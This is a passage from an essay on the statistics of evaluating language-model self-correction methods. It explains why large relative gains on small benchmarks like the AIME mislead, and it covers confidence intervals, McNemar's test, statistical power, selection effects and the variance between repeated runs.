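Llama gains more than Qwen by the mean of ratios but less by the other two calculations. Llama's mean accuracy rises by 34 points, compared with 17 for Qwen.

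The mean of ratios also gives more weight to gains than to losses, since a score that doubles counts as +100% but one that halves counts as only −50%. If a model goes from 10% to 20% on one test and from 20% to 10% on another, its mean accuracy has not changed, yet its average relative gain is 25%. The average can even be positive when total accuracy falls. Wan and colleagues ran several older methods, including SELF-TICK, in which the model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for the task and revises any point its answer fails. With GPT-4o, SELF-TICK lowered the total number of right answers from 124 to 117. The mean of the five relative gains is still +11%, because GPT-4o gained 76% on Game of 24, where its first score was low, and lost smaller percentages on two tests where it had started higher.

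### Tests that models have nearly solved

By late 2025 the strongest models had little left to gain on the AIME. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) gave each model four attempts at every problem, and GPT-5 averaged 95.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. By April 2026 the top eleven models on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which combines the 2024 and 2025 papers, were within 2.5 points of one another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%. Vals AI ran every model eight times on the 60 questions, so Gemini got 9 of 480 answers wrong.

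Models do equally well on AIME 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 97% in MathArena's tests. A November 2026 comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. Vals AI no longer runs the AIME on new models, and MathArena has retired it.

A model that scores 97% on a 30-item test misses about one problem per run, so even a perfect self-correction method could raise its score by only about 3%. Large percentage gains on the AIME can now come only from weaker models. Of the 96 entries on Vals AI's list, 35 score below 50% and could therefore gain more than 100%. Most of those are older models or models that ran without extended reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues write that the AIME is still useful for testing smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. It still serves those purposes well, but a gain on a small model doesn't show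 that a leading model would gain anything.

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. A harder test shows the differences that remain. In 2025 GPT-5 and GLM 4.5 scored 95.0% and 93.3% on the AIME, but 90.0% and 71.3% on CMIMC, a harder contest run by Carnegie Mellon students. Beam, Inkling and GLM 5.2 are within about two points of one another on AIME 2026, but they score 16.3%, 5.4% and 20.9% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

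A ceiling can also hide the value of a method. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes software that runs a model as an agent, and compares it with each developer's own agent on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, worth 42 points. With the software, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with both agents, so we can't tell from this contest whether the software helps it. The practical ceiling for the weaker models was below 42, because none of them solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. GLM 5.2 recovered 53% of the points it had lost with its developer's agent, or 79% if Problem 3 is excluded.

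Faulty questions can lower a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues collected problems that the best models of 2025 could not solve. At a late stage they had 24, and they discarded half after checking them, mostly because flaws made them unsolvable. Faulty questions may account for a large share of a very strong model's last few errors, and a revision step cannot fix those.

Developers respond to saturation by dropping old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on two older benchmarks, MMLU and MATH-500, but adds that developers may leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost. Researchers can also look at how models reach their right answers. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared pairs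 of correct solutions, and researchers used its judgements to predict how each solver would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. In mathematics, however, the method did no better than those scores in three of the five half-year periods tested.

### Absolute and relative risk in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem much earlier, because many diseases are rare and a small change in a small risk is a large percentage change. If a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, the absolute risk reduction is 1 percentage point and the relative risk reduction is 50%. In October 1995 the British drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*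 (Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2007) reports that many women stopped taking the pill, and cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

CONSORT, the guideline that many medical journals apply to reports of randomised trials, recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes. The reader can then see the doubling and also how small the risk was. For a benchmark, "from 2 to 6 of 30" gives the same information more briefly, since a reader can work out all four measures from it.

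Relative risk reduction in medicine is, despite its name, closer to error reduction than to relative gain. Trials usually count bad outcomes, and it is the share of them that a treatment prevents. Doctors find it useful because they can apply it to patients with different risks. A drug that prevents a quarter of strokes spares 5 in 100 patients whose risk is 20%, and 1 in 400 whose risk is 1%. This works only if the relative effect is about the same in both groups. Jonathan Deeks (2002) compared several hundred systematic reviews and found that relative measures varied less from trial to trial than absolute ones.

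No one has shown a pattern this regular for self-correction. Wan and colleagues tested SELF-THOUGHT with six models on AIME 2025 and found relative gains from 0 to 400% and error reductions from 0 to 27%. Error reduction varies less here, but still too much to predict a seventh model's gain from the other six.

### Normalized gain in physics teaching

Error reduction has the same formula as normalized gain, a measure used in physics teaching. Hake (1998) collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with about 6,500 students, who took a test of basic concepts before and after the course. Classes that began with low scores tended to gain more points, which made it hard to compare teaching methods. Hake therefore divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made. A class that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalized gain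 is 0.5.

The average normalized gain was 0.23 in 14 courses with traditional lectures and 0.48 in 48 courses where students worked through problems and discussed them. Normalized gain had almost no correlation with the classes' starting scores, which Hake took as evidence that it was a fair way to compare courses.

Later studies disputed that. Vincent Coletta and Jeffrey Phillips (2005) studied individual students at four universities and found that at three of them, students with higher starting scores also had higher normalized gains. Jayson Nissen and colleagues (2018) concluded that the measure favours groups that start with high scores. If so, a course full of well-prepared students can look better taught than it was. Error reduction may also make methods look better when researchers test them on strong models. The three SELF-THOUGHT results in the table above fit that pattern, since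 error reduction rises from 14% to 41% to 75% as the baseline rises, although they come from three different tests.

Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings (2007) pointed out that normalized gain gives equal losses very different values depending on the starting score. A student who drops from 90% to 80% has a normalized gain of −1, while one who drops from 20% to 10% has −0.125. Marx and Cummings proposed dividing losses by the starting score instead. Self-correction can produce far more extreme cases. With SELF-TICK, o3-mini fell from 85 correct Game of 24 puzzles to none. Its errors rose from 13 to 98, an error reduction of −654%, while its loss relative to the starting score was 100%.

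### When a relative figure is the right one

A relative figure is the right one when it is proportional to the cost or benefit someone cares about. Suppose a company uses a model to sort lists and pays people to fix the ones it gets wrong. An improvement from 90% to 97.5% removes three quarters of that work, which the 75% error reduction describes much better than the 8% relative gain in accuracy.

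Relative gain is a suitable measure when a program can easily check answers and discard the wrong ones, as in Game of 24. Raising the success rate from 1 in 15 attempts to 1 in 5 is a relative gain of 200%, and it cuts the average number of attempts per right answer from 15 to 5. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the AIME, because a user with a new problem has no answer key and cannot tell which attempts to keep.

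Even in the favourable case, the comparison has to include the number of model calls each method uses. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o-mini got 2 right answers from 30 calls without SELF-THOUGHT and 6 from 90 calls with one round of it, which is one right answer per 15 calls in both cases.

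## Probability: what a score on thirty problems can establish

GPT-4o-mini answered 2 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems correctly before SELF-THOUGHT and 6 after one round. Both counts could easily have been different with another random seed or 30 other problems of the same kind, so they are not exact measures of what the model can do. The percentages so far don't account for this variation, which we can estimate with probability theory.

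### Two kinds of luck

A score depends on which questions are in the test and on how the model happened to answer them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger population.

Suppose the model answers item i correctly with probability pᵢ. If it answers the item k times, its share of right answers varies around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, or the standard error when the quantity is an estimate.) The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all possible items is the within-item variance, W. Items also differ in difficulty, and the variance of the pᵢ themselves is the between-item variance, B. For a randomly chosen item the two add up, so its score has a variance of B + W / k. Averaging over n independent items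 divides this by n:

variance of the mean score = (B + W / k) / n

More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

When every answer is either right or wrong, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. The variance of a single run on n items is therefore p(1 − p) / n, whether the variation comes from the choice of items or from randomness in the answers. For a model with a true accuracy of 20%, the standard error on a 30-item test is 7.3 points, or about two problems.

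### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that could have been in the test. The variance for benchmark accuracy is W / (k × n), because the items are fixed and B drops out. The whole formula applies to generalized accuracy.

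The difference matters most when researchers run a small test many times. Miller works through a case in which item difficulty is spread evenly, so that pᵢ is as likely to be near 10% as near 50% or 90%. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. On 30 items, those values give the following standard errors:

| Runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
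| 8 | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points |

After 64 runs we know the model's accuracy on these 30 problems to within a point or two, but we know little more about its accuracy on 30 new problems than we did after 8 runs. A single run on 90 problems would estimate generalized accuracy as precisely as unlimited runs on 30.

Either accuracy on a fixed set of questions or generalized accuracy can be the right quantity to measure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where a learner only needs to know the answers on the list. But the 2025 AIME problems have already been solved, so a paper that reports a gain on them is nearly always making a claim about generalized accuracy, even if it never uses the term.

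The right error bars for a score depend on whether it is meant to describe accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on similar questions too (generalized accuracy). According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of AI 800-3, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n) suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's tests, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be correct, because one model may be reliably better on the benchmark's questions without our knowing that it would be better on others.

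Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for every question, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, and it separates B from W. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, though the average scores don't show this.

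Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the within-item luck. At that setting the model always gives its most likely answer. In a true-or-false test, an item that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and an item it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. W falls to zero, but in the evenly spread case B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score on 30 items would then be the same in every run, and its standard error as an estimate of generalized accuracy would be 9.1 points however many runs the researchers added.

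### An interval for one score

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method takes the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and estimates the standard error from that same score. It works because of the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

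The 95% normal-approximation (Wald) interval is unreliable for low scores on 30 items. For 2 of 30 it runs from −2.3% to 15.6%, though accuracy cannot be negative. For 0 of 30 it has zero width, as if 30 failures proved that the model could never solve such a problem.

The less visible fault is that an unluckily low score also makes the interval too narrow. A model with a true accuracy of 10% will get 0 or 1 of 30 items right in 18% of runs, and in all of those the interval ends below 10%. In rarer runs the whole interval lies above 10%, so overall the "95%" interval contains the true value only 81% of the time.

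Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on 80,000 simulated benchmark results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, where they knew the true accuracy. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much their average varies, also did badly. Miller recommends the normal approximation, but for tests with a large number of questions, and his examples mostly have thousands. For a 30-item test, Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right, and their alternatives take no extra work.

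One of these is the Wilson interval, from 1927. For each possible true accuracy p, it asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of from the observed score. The interval contains every p that passes. If s is the observed score as a proportion and z is 1.96, its two ends are

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

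For the model with a true accuracy of 10%, Wilson intervals contain the true value 97% of the time.

The other is a Bayesian interval. The researcher first assumes that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. After r right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Under the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

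| Score | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0.1% to 11.2% |
| 2 of 30 | −2.3% to 15.6% | 1.8% to 21.3% | 2.0% to 21.4% |
| 6 of 30 | 5.7% to 34.3% | 9.5% to 37.3% | 9.6% to 37.5% |

The last two columns are almost identical. GPT-4o-mini's first score on AIME 2025 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 2% to 21%, and its revised score with one of about 10% to 37%.

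*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) computes Bayesian intervals for repeated runs. It gives each item its own unknown success probability, updates that probability after every run, and averages over the items. This measures benchmark accuracy, since the items stay fixed. The method needs many runs because the starting assumption applies to each item separately. After one run with 2 of 30 right, it would estimate the model's accuracy at 36%. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models up to 80 times on each test, including both AIME papers, and after that many runs the starting assumption hardly matters.

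### Repairs against damage

The Wilson intervals for 2 and 6 of 30 overlap between about 10% and 21%. Hariri and colleagues suggest not declaring a winner when intervals overlap. This cautious rule can miss real differences, particularly when both scores come from the same items. If a model goes from 12 to 18 of 30 by fixing six wrong answers and keeping all its correct ones, the intervals (25% to 58% and 42% to 75%) overlap widely, even though every change was an improvement.

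Comparing the answers problem by problem removes much of the noise, because a problem that is hard the first time is usually hard the second time too. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. The scores of two answers from one model to the same problem should usually be at least as strongly correlated.

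McNemar's test is the standard test for before-and-after results of this kind. It uses only the items whose result changed, either from wrong to right (a repair) or from right to wrong (damage). Suppose the revised answer is no better than a fresh attempt at the same problem. An item with success probability p is then repaired with probability (1 − p) × p and damaged with probability p × (1 − p). These are equal, so each changed item is equally likely to be a repair or damage.

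On AIME 2025, four items changed and all four were repairs. Without a real effect, each changed item would be as likely to be damaged as repaired, so the probability of four repairs would be 1/2⁴, or 1/16. The usual two-sided test also counts the opposite result, four items damaged and none repaired. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the revision made no difference, is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

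When some items change in the other direction, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o-mini repaired five answers and damaged two. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven coin tosses, 29 have two or fewer tails, so the two-sided p-value is 58/128, or 0.45. The p-value is 2/2³⁶, about 3 in 100 billion, on Word Sorting, with 36 repaired answers and none damaged. It is below one in a trillion on Game of 24, with 50 repaired and two damaged.

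So among the three gains in the headline of Wan and colleagues, the largest percentage has by far the weakest evidence. This is because a very large relative gain is only possible from a low starting score, and on a short test both that score and the improvement amount to a few correct answers.

Some statisticians consider this exact version of McNemar's test too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a case much like AIME 2025. Of 21 children, 2 had overly reactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards, with seven new cases and one recovery. The exact p-value is 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often several versions of the test give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged under 1%, although the threshold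 was 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario, and it gives a p-value of 0.039 for the children.

For AIME 2025 the mid-p value is 0.0625, while the version of the test that uses the normal approximation gives 0.046, just under the 0.05 threshold. The result is borderline because it is significant only under the most lenient of three reasonable tests. When luck alone changes four items, all four change in the same direction one time in eight.

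With 30 items, a p-value below 0.05 on the exact test requires at least six repairs if there is no damage, eight if there is one case of damage, and ten if there are two. The mid-p version requires one fewer repair in each case. Even the lowest exact-test threshold, six repairs with no damage, is a net gain of 20 percentage points.

### An interval for the percentage

A p-value does not tell a reader how large the gain might be. For that, one can calculate an interval for the relative gain itself. Ratios are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, work through a medical example, and the formula that matches their figures is simple when written in terms of repairs and damage:

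standard error of ln(after / before) = √((repaired + damaged) / (before × after))

Here "before" and "after" are numbers of correct answers. On AIME 2025 the ratio is 6/2 = 3, whose natural logarithm is 1.099. The logarithm's standard error is √(4 / (2 × 6)), or 0.577. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.033 to 2.230. Taking exponentials gives a ratio between 0.97 and 9.3, so the relative gain lies between −3% and +830%.

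The same calculation for all five of GPT-4o-mini's results gives this:

| Test | Right answers | Repaired | Damaged | Relative gain | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2 to 6 of 30 | 4 | 0 | 200% | −3% to +830% | 0.125 |
| Game of 24 | 38 to 86 of 98 | 50 | 2 | 126% | +77% to +190% | below 10⁻¹² |
| Word Sorting | 44 to 80 of 80 | 36 | 0 | 82% | +49% to +122% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
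| AIME 2024 | 6 to 9 of 30 | 5 | 2 | 50% | −26% to +204% | 0.45 |
| CheckmateInOne | 23 to 25 of 75 | 11 | 9 | 9% | −25% to +57% | 0.82 |

The reported 200% gain is consistent with a method that has no effect and with one that multiplies the model's score by nine. The true gain may also be no larger than the one on AIME 2024, where the reported gain was 50%. Each interval contains the other reported gain, so ranking the two by percentage means very little.

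These intervals are approximate. Hirji and Fagerland warn that methods can disagree noticeably when data are sparse, which happens when there are far more changes in one direction than in the other, or when both scores are close to 0% or 100%. The changes in all three headline results are lopsided in this way, so the −3% on AIME 2025 is only an approximate boundary. The interval still shows that the data are consistent with almost every plausible gain.

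Bowyer and colleagues express the same uncertainty another way, using the Bayesian distributions for the two scores to calculate the probability that the revised accuracy is truly higher. For scores of 2 and 6 out of 30, treated as independent, that probability is 93%. This sounds more encouraging than p = 0.125, but it concerns only the direction of the change, so a true increase from 10% to 11% would also count as an improvement.

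### How many items a small gain needs

The other question about a small test is what it can miss. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the number of items this takes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gain in accuracy and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

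If a method turns 10% of all items from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, its true gain is 5 points. The difference is +1 for an item that becomes right, −1 for one that becomes wrong and 0 for the rest, so V is the share of items that change minus the square of the gain, 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475. The formula gives 464 items and a version built for McNemar's test gives 469, so the test needs about 470 items, or more than 15 years of AIME papers.

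The number of items needed depends heavily on how many answers the revision changes. A method that repairs 5% of items and damages none also gains 5 points, but about 150 items are enough to detect it. One that repairs 20% and damages 15% needs about 1,090. The final score is the same in all three cases, so the scores alone are not enough to work out the necessary test size.

Repeated runs reduce only part of V. Miller splits V into a between-item part, which reflects real differences in how much each item benefits, and the within-item variance of each method divided by its number of runs. In his example, with evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of item scores, the between-item part is 1/9. The smallest difference a 30-item test could then detect with 80% power would be 34 points with one run of each method, 19 points with ten, and 17 points with unlimited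 runs.

Wang's measurements suggest that this is too pessimistic for closely related systems. He compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, 500 mathematics problems that each model had answered 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same saved copy of a model and were tested on software tasks. Averaging over repeated attempts at each question can therefore make a comparison several times more sensitive.

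A model and its self-corrected version should resemble each other more than two unrelated models do, which makes repeated runs more useful. But a method like SELF-THOUGHT can change how a model approaches only some kinds of item, which increases the between-item part of the variance. Researchers can only measure this by running both versions several times and publishing the results for each item.

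### Why the gains that pass are too large

On 30 items, the 5-point method should produce about three repairs and one or two cases of damage. To pass the exact test, it needs at least six repairs if there is no damage, and more if there is any. The probability of a significant gain is about 2%.

On a thirty-problem test, a true gain of 5 points reaches significance only when the measured gain is at least 20 points, four times the true value. The average significant gain is 22 points. If the model first solved 6 of the 30 problems, the paper would report a relative gain of at least 100% for a method whose true relative gain is 25%. This can happen without anyone cheating or making a mistake.

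Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error. The exaggeration ratio is the factor by which a significant estimate overstates the true effect, here about 4.4. They also define a type S (sign) error, a significant result in the wrong direction. Here, about 1% of significant results would be type S errors.

The calculation requires a guess at the true effect, and a guess that is too high makes the exaggeration look small. University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* says researchers commonly overestimate effects when planning studies. A true gain of 5 points is only one possible guess. If a method truly corrects 40% of all items and breaks none, 30 items are plenty and there is almost no exaggeration.

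Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he recommends Type S and Type M calculations to others but would not usually use them directly, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends the calculations quite forcefully, both before and after collecting data. Gelman's objection concerns what researchers should calculate for their own studies. It does not affect the exaggeration, which follows from the arithmetic wherever a filter lets only large estimates through.

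Statistical significance is only one such filter. GPT-4o-mini's result on AIME 2025 was not significant, at least by the exact test, but it passed another filter when Wan and colleagues chose it as one of the three GPT-4o-mini results to quote in their introduction.

### The best of many results

Wan and colleagues tested six models on five tests, which gives 30 results for one round of SELF-THOUGHT. Their main table has 20 of them, for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The relative gains in that table range from 0 to 200%, with a median of 16%. The three headline gains are the largest, third largest and fifth largest.

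Luck alone produces some large percentage gains when there are many results to choose from. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 30 items, and a "correction" step merely answers again, the second score is at least double the first in 21% of cases and at least triple, a gain of 200% or more, in 10%. With four such models, the chance that at least one doubles its score or better is 62%. These figures are lower when the items differ in difficulty, because the model then tends to solve the same ones each time, but the problem remains in real tests. Most of the tripled scores start from a first run with only one right answer, so they come from bad luck in the first run as much as good luck in the second.

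The same problem affects p-values. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons of methods that do nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. GPT-4o-mini's results on Word Sorting and Game of 24 easily meet that threshold. On an AIME paper, a method would need to repair at least ten problems, even if it damaged none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a toolkit that automatically makes a similar adjustment by widening its intervals to allow for all the comparisons at once. It also marks conditions that are statistically tied.

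Selection explains the size of the headline figures much better than it explains the method's overall record. Across all 30 results, SELF-THOUGHT raised the score 26 times, left it unchanged three times and lowered it once, when Llama-3.3-70B went from 6 chess positions to 2. A step that did nothing would have lowered about as many scores as it raised. The results are not independent, because all the models worked on the same problems, but that alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided record. There is therefore good evidence that the method helps these models on these tests, but poor evidence that it tripled GPT-4o-mini's ability at the AIME.

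### Many puzzles of one type

Every calculation so far assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. For Game of 24, that population is Game of 24 puzzles. A p-value below one in a trillion is very strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini scores higher on such puzzles with SELF-THOUGHT, but almost no evidence about other kinds of problem.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a score varies when test problems share templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates many variants by changing names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the questions and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates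 with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Variants of one template add little information because the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency on a scale that normally runs from 0, where results on related items are uncorrelated, to 1, where they are always the same. With m items per group, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so using 10 variants of each multiplies the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

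Grouping reduces the effective sample size less when results within a group are less correlated. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, a typical ρ was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for groups, and on one reading-comprehension benchmark it was three times the ordinary one. But such corrections estimate the differences between groups by comparing the groups in the test, so they need a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole projects from sets of 40 tasks that all came from one project, there was no second project to compare, and the resulting intervals never contained the true score.

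A test made up entirely of Game of 24 puzzles or word lists covers only one kind of reasoning task, so it provides little evidence that self-correction improves reasoning in general. The 98 Game of 24 puzzles provide overwhelming evidence about that very narrow skill, but they count as only one item in a sample of reasoning tasks. The AIME tests a fairly broad skill, because its problems range over algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, but with only 30 problems it provides weak evidence about that skill.

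For the broader claim, the natural unit to count is the type of task. GPT-4o-mini improved on all five of its tests, but two were AIME papers, so the tests cover four types. If SELF-THOUGHT were as likely to hurt as to help on a new type of task, results on all four would move in the same direction one time in eight, which again gives a p-value of 0.125.

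## Repeated runs and re-evaluations: how far scores move and which gains held up

The calculations so far predict how much a score should vary, but researchers have also measured the variation by testing the same model many times. They have also retested published methods under the same conditions. Most of these experiments test new ways of training models, and only a few test self-correction. But they use the same small exams, and many of the gains they check are as large as those in self-correction papers.

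### Reruns with only the seed changed

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed. Six of the models have 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and three have 7 billion. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 points on AMC 2023.

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between runs as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high. When a model answers 30 fixed problems independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed 9.1 points, the value for a model with a 50% chance on every problem. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs. That gap is about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce it. This is close to their later results for 33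 models run ten times each on AIME 2024, where the median standard deviation was 3.9 points, or a little more than one problem.

On a 30-problem benchmark, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points is enough to hide a small gain or create a false one. Two runs of the same model will differ by at least two problems more than a third of the time. If the model averages 6 right answers, a difference of two problems is a relative gain or loss of about a third.

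Repeated runs on the same problems give only a rough estimate of how well a model would do on similar ones. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger model DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. If all 30 problems were equally hard for it, the standard deviation would be 8.3 points. The lower figure means that it nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others, and that about two thirds of the total variance comes from differences between problems. After ten runs, the standard error is 1.5 points for its accuracy on these 30 problems but about 7 points for its accuracy on similar problems in general.

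Averaging a few runs does not remove the problem. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that two evaluations of the same model, each the average of five runs, could differ by 5 to 10 points on the AIME. This was true of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models as well as their own 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, so they ran AIME 2025 at least 50 times. Further training raised the original Phi-4's score on AIME 2025 by more than 50 points, which is far larger than this noise.

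Average scores become stable with enough runs. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four sizes of R1-Distill with 64 attempts per problem, then repeated the whole experiment. Each model's two averages differed by at most 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and 0.4 points on AIME 2025. With 32 attempts, scores were generally about 1 point from the 64-attempt average.

A longer test also reduces the spread between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-language models, gives the standard deviation over three seeds for each model and benchmark. It was under 1 point in almost 90% of cases. On a test of 100 questions about long documents, it averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. On ArabicMMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions, it averaged 0.2 points or less. ArabicMMLU has about 140 times as many questions, so the square-root rule predicts a spread about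 12 times smaller, which is close to the measured difference.

Wang, whose noise measurements appear in the previous section, also compared many pairs of models. When two models each answer the same n questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n). Here p is the accuracy of one of the models. On 30 problems with an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 8.4 points, so a difference has to be about 16 points to be significant. Readers can do this calculation for a published table that has no error bars.

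Comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs both reduce the difference in scores needed for significance. Wang gives the example of two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis treats their results as unrelated, the difference must be about 12 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. In an experiment with two training runs on 500 software tasks, the difference was a borderline 1.7 standard errors when Wang compared single answers task by task, and a clear 3.5 when he averaged the answers from five neighbouring stages of training.

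### Reruns that change rankings and single answers

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems in Spanish and English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each combination three times. They then compared the model ranking from each single run with the ranking from all three runs. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, at least one pair of models changed places. Each three-run ranking includes the single run being compared with it, so a ranking from entirely separate runs would probably disagree more often.

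The extra runs did not change any conclusion about which differences were statistically significant. One run was enough to show the large gaps between the leading model and most of the others. Single runs were unreliable mainly for ranking models with similar scores, and scores are also similar when a method solves only a few more problems than its baseline.

Models changed their answers to individual problems far more often than one would expect from their total scores. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 family changed its answers on about 35% of the problems, compared with about 10% for Grok-4, a newer model from xAI. GPT-4o-mini, the model with the 200% gain in Wan and colleagues' headline, was among the least consistent.

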